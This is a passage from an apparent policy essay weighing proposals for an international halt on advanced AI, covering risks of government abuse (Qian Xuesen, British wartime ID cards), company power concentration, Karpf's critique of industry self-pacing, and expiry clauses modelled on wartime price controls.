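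A halt would not require anything like this, but it would give governments lists of the people who know how to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues think there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people. If relations with China worsened, American officials might well treat researchers born there as suspects. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech whom it suspected of being a communist. After five years under restrictions he left for China, where he led its missile programme.

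Less dramatic powers can also spread beyond their original purposes. Britain issued identity cards in 1939 for conscription, rationing and national security. By 1950 about 39 government agencies were using the records, and the police routinely asked to see people's cards. The government abolished the cards in 1952, after a driver refused to show his and the judges in his case criticised the routine checks.

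Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement, but consider the present course more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse of the agreement, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states at once. Yudkowsky and Soares add that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies. The comparison with a company dictatorship will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming will see new powers over computing and research with no greater danger to justify them.

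Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow. An agreement among the leading companies could protect their position from newcomers, whatever its purpose. Amodei also wants laws, and presents voluntary cooperation as a stopgap until legislators catch up. Evaluators who answered to the public instead of the companies would address Karpf's objection more fully.

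As a safeguard, Congress gave the law behind wartime price controls an expiry date and had to vote each time to extend it. The law lapsed in 1946 amid a dispute over how to renew it. A similar expiry date would make a halt on AI harder to abuse, but it would also give companies a date to wait for and leave each government in the agreement unsure whether the others would renew.
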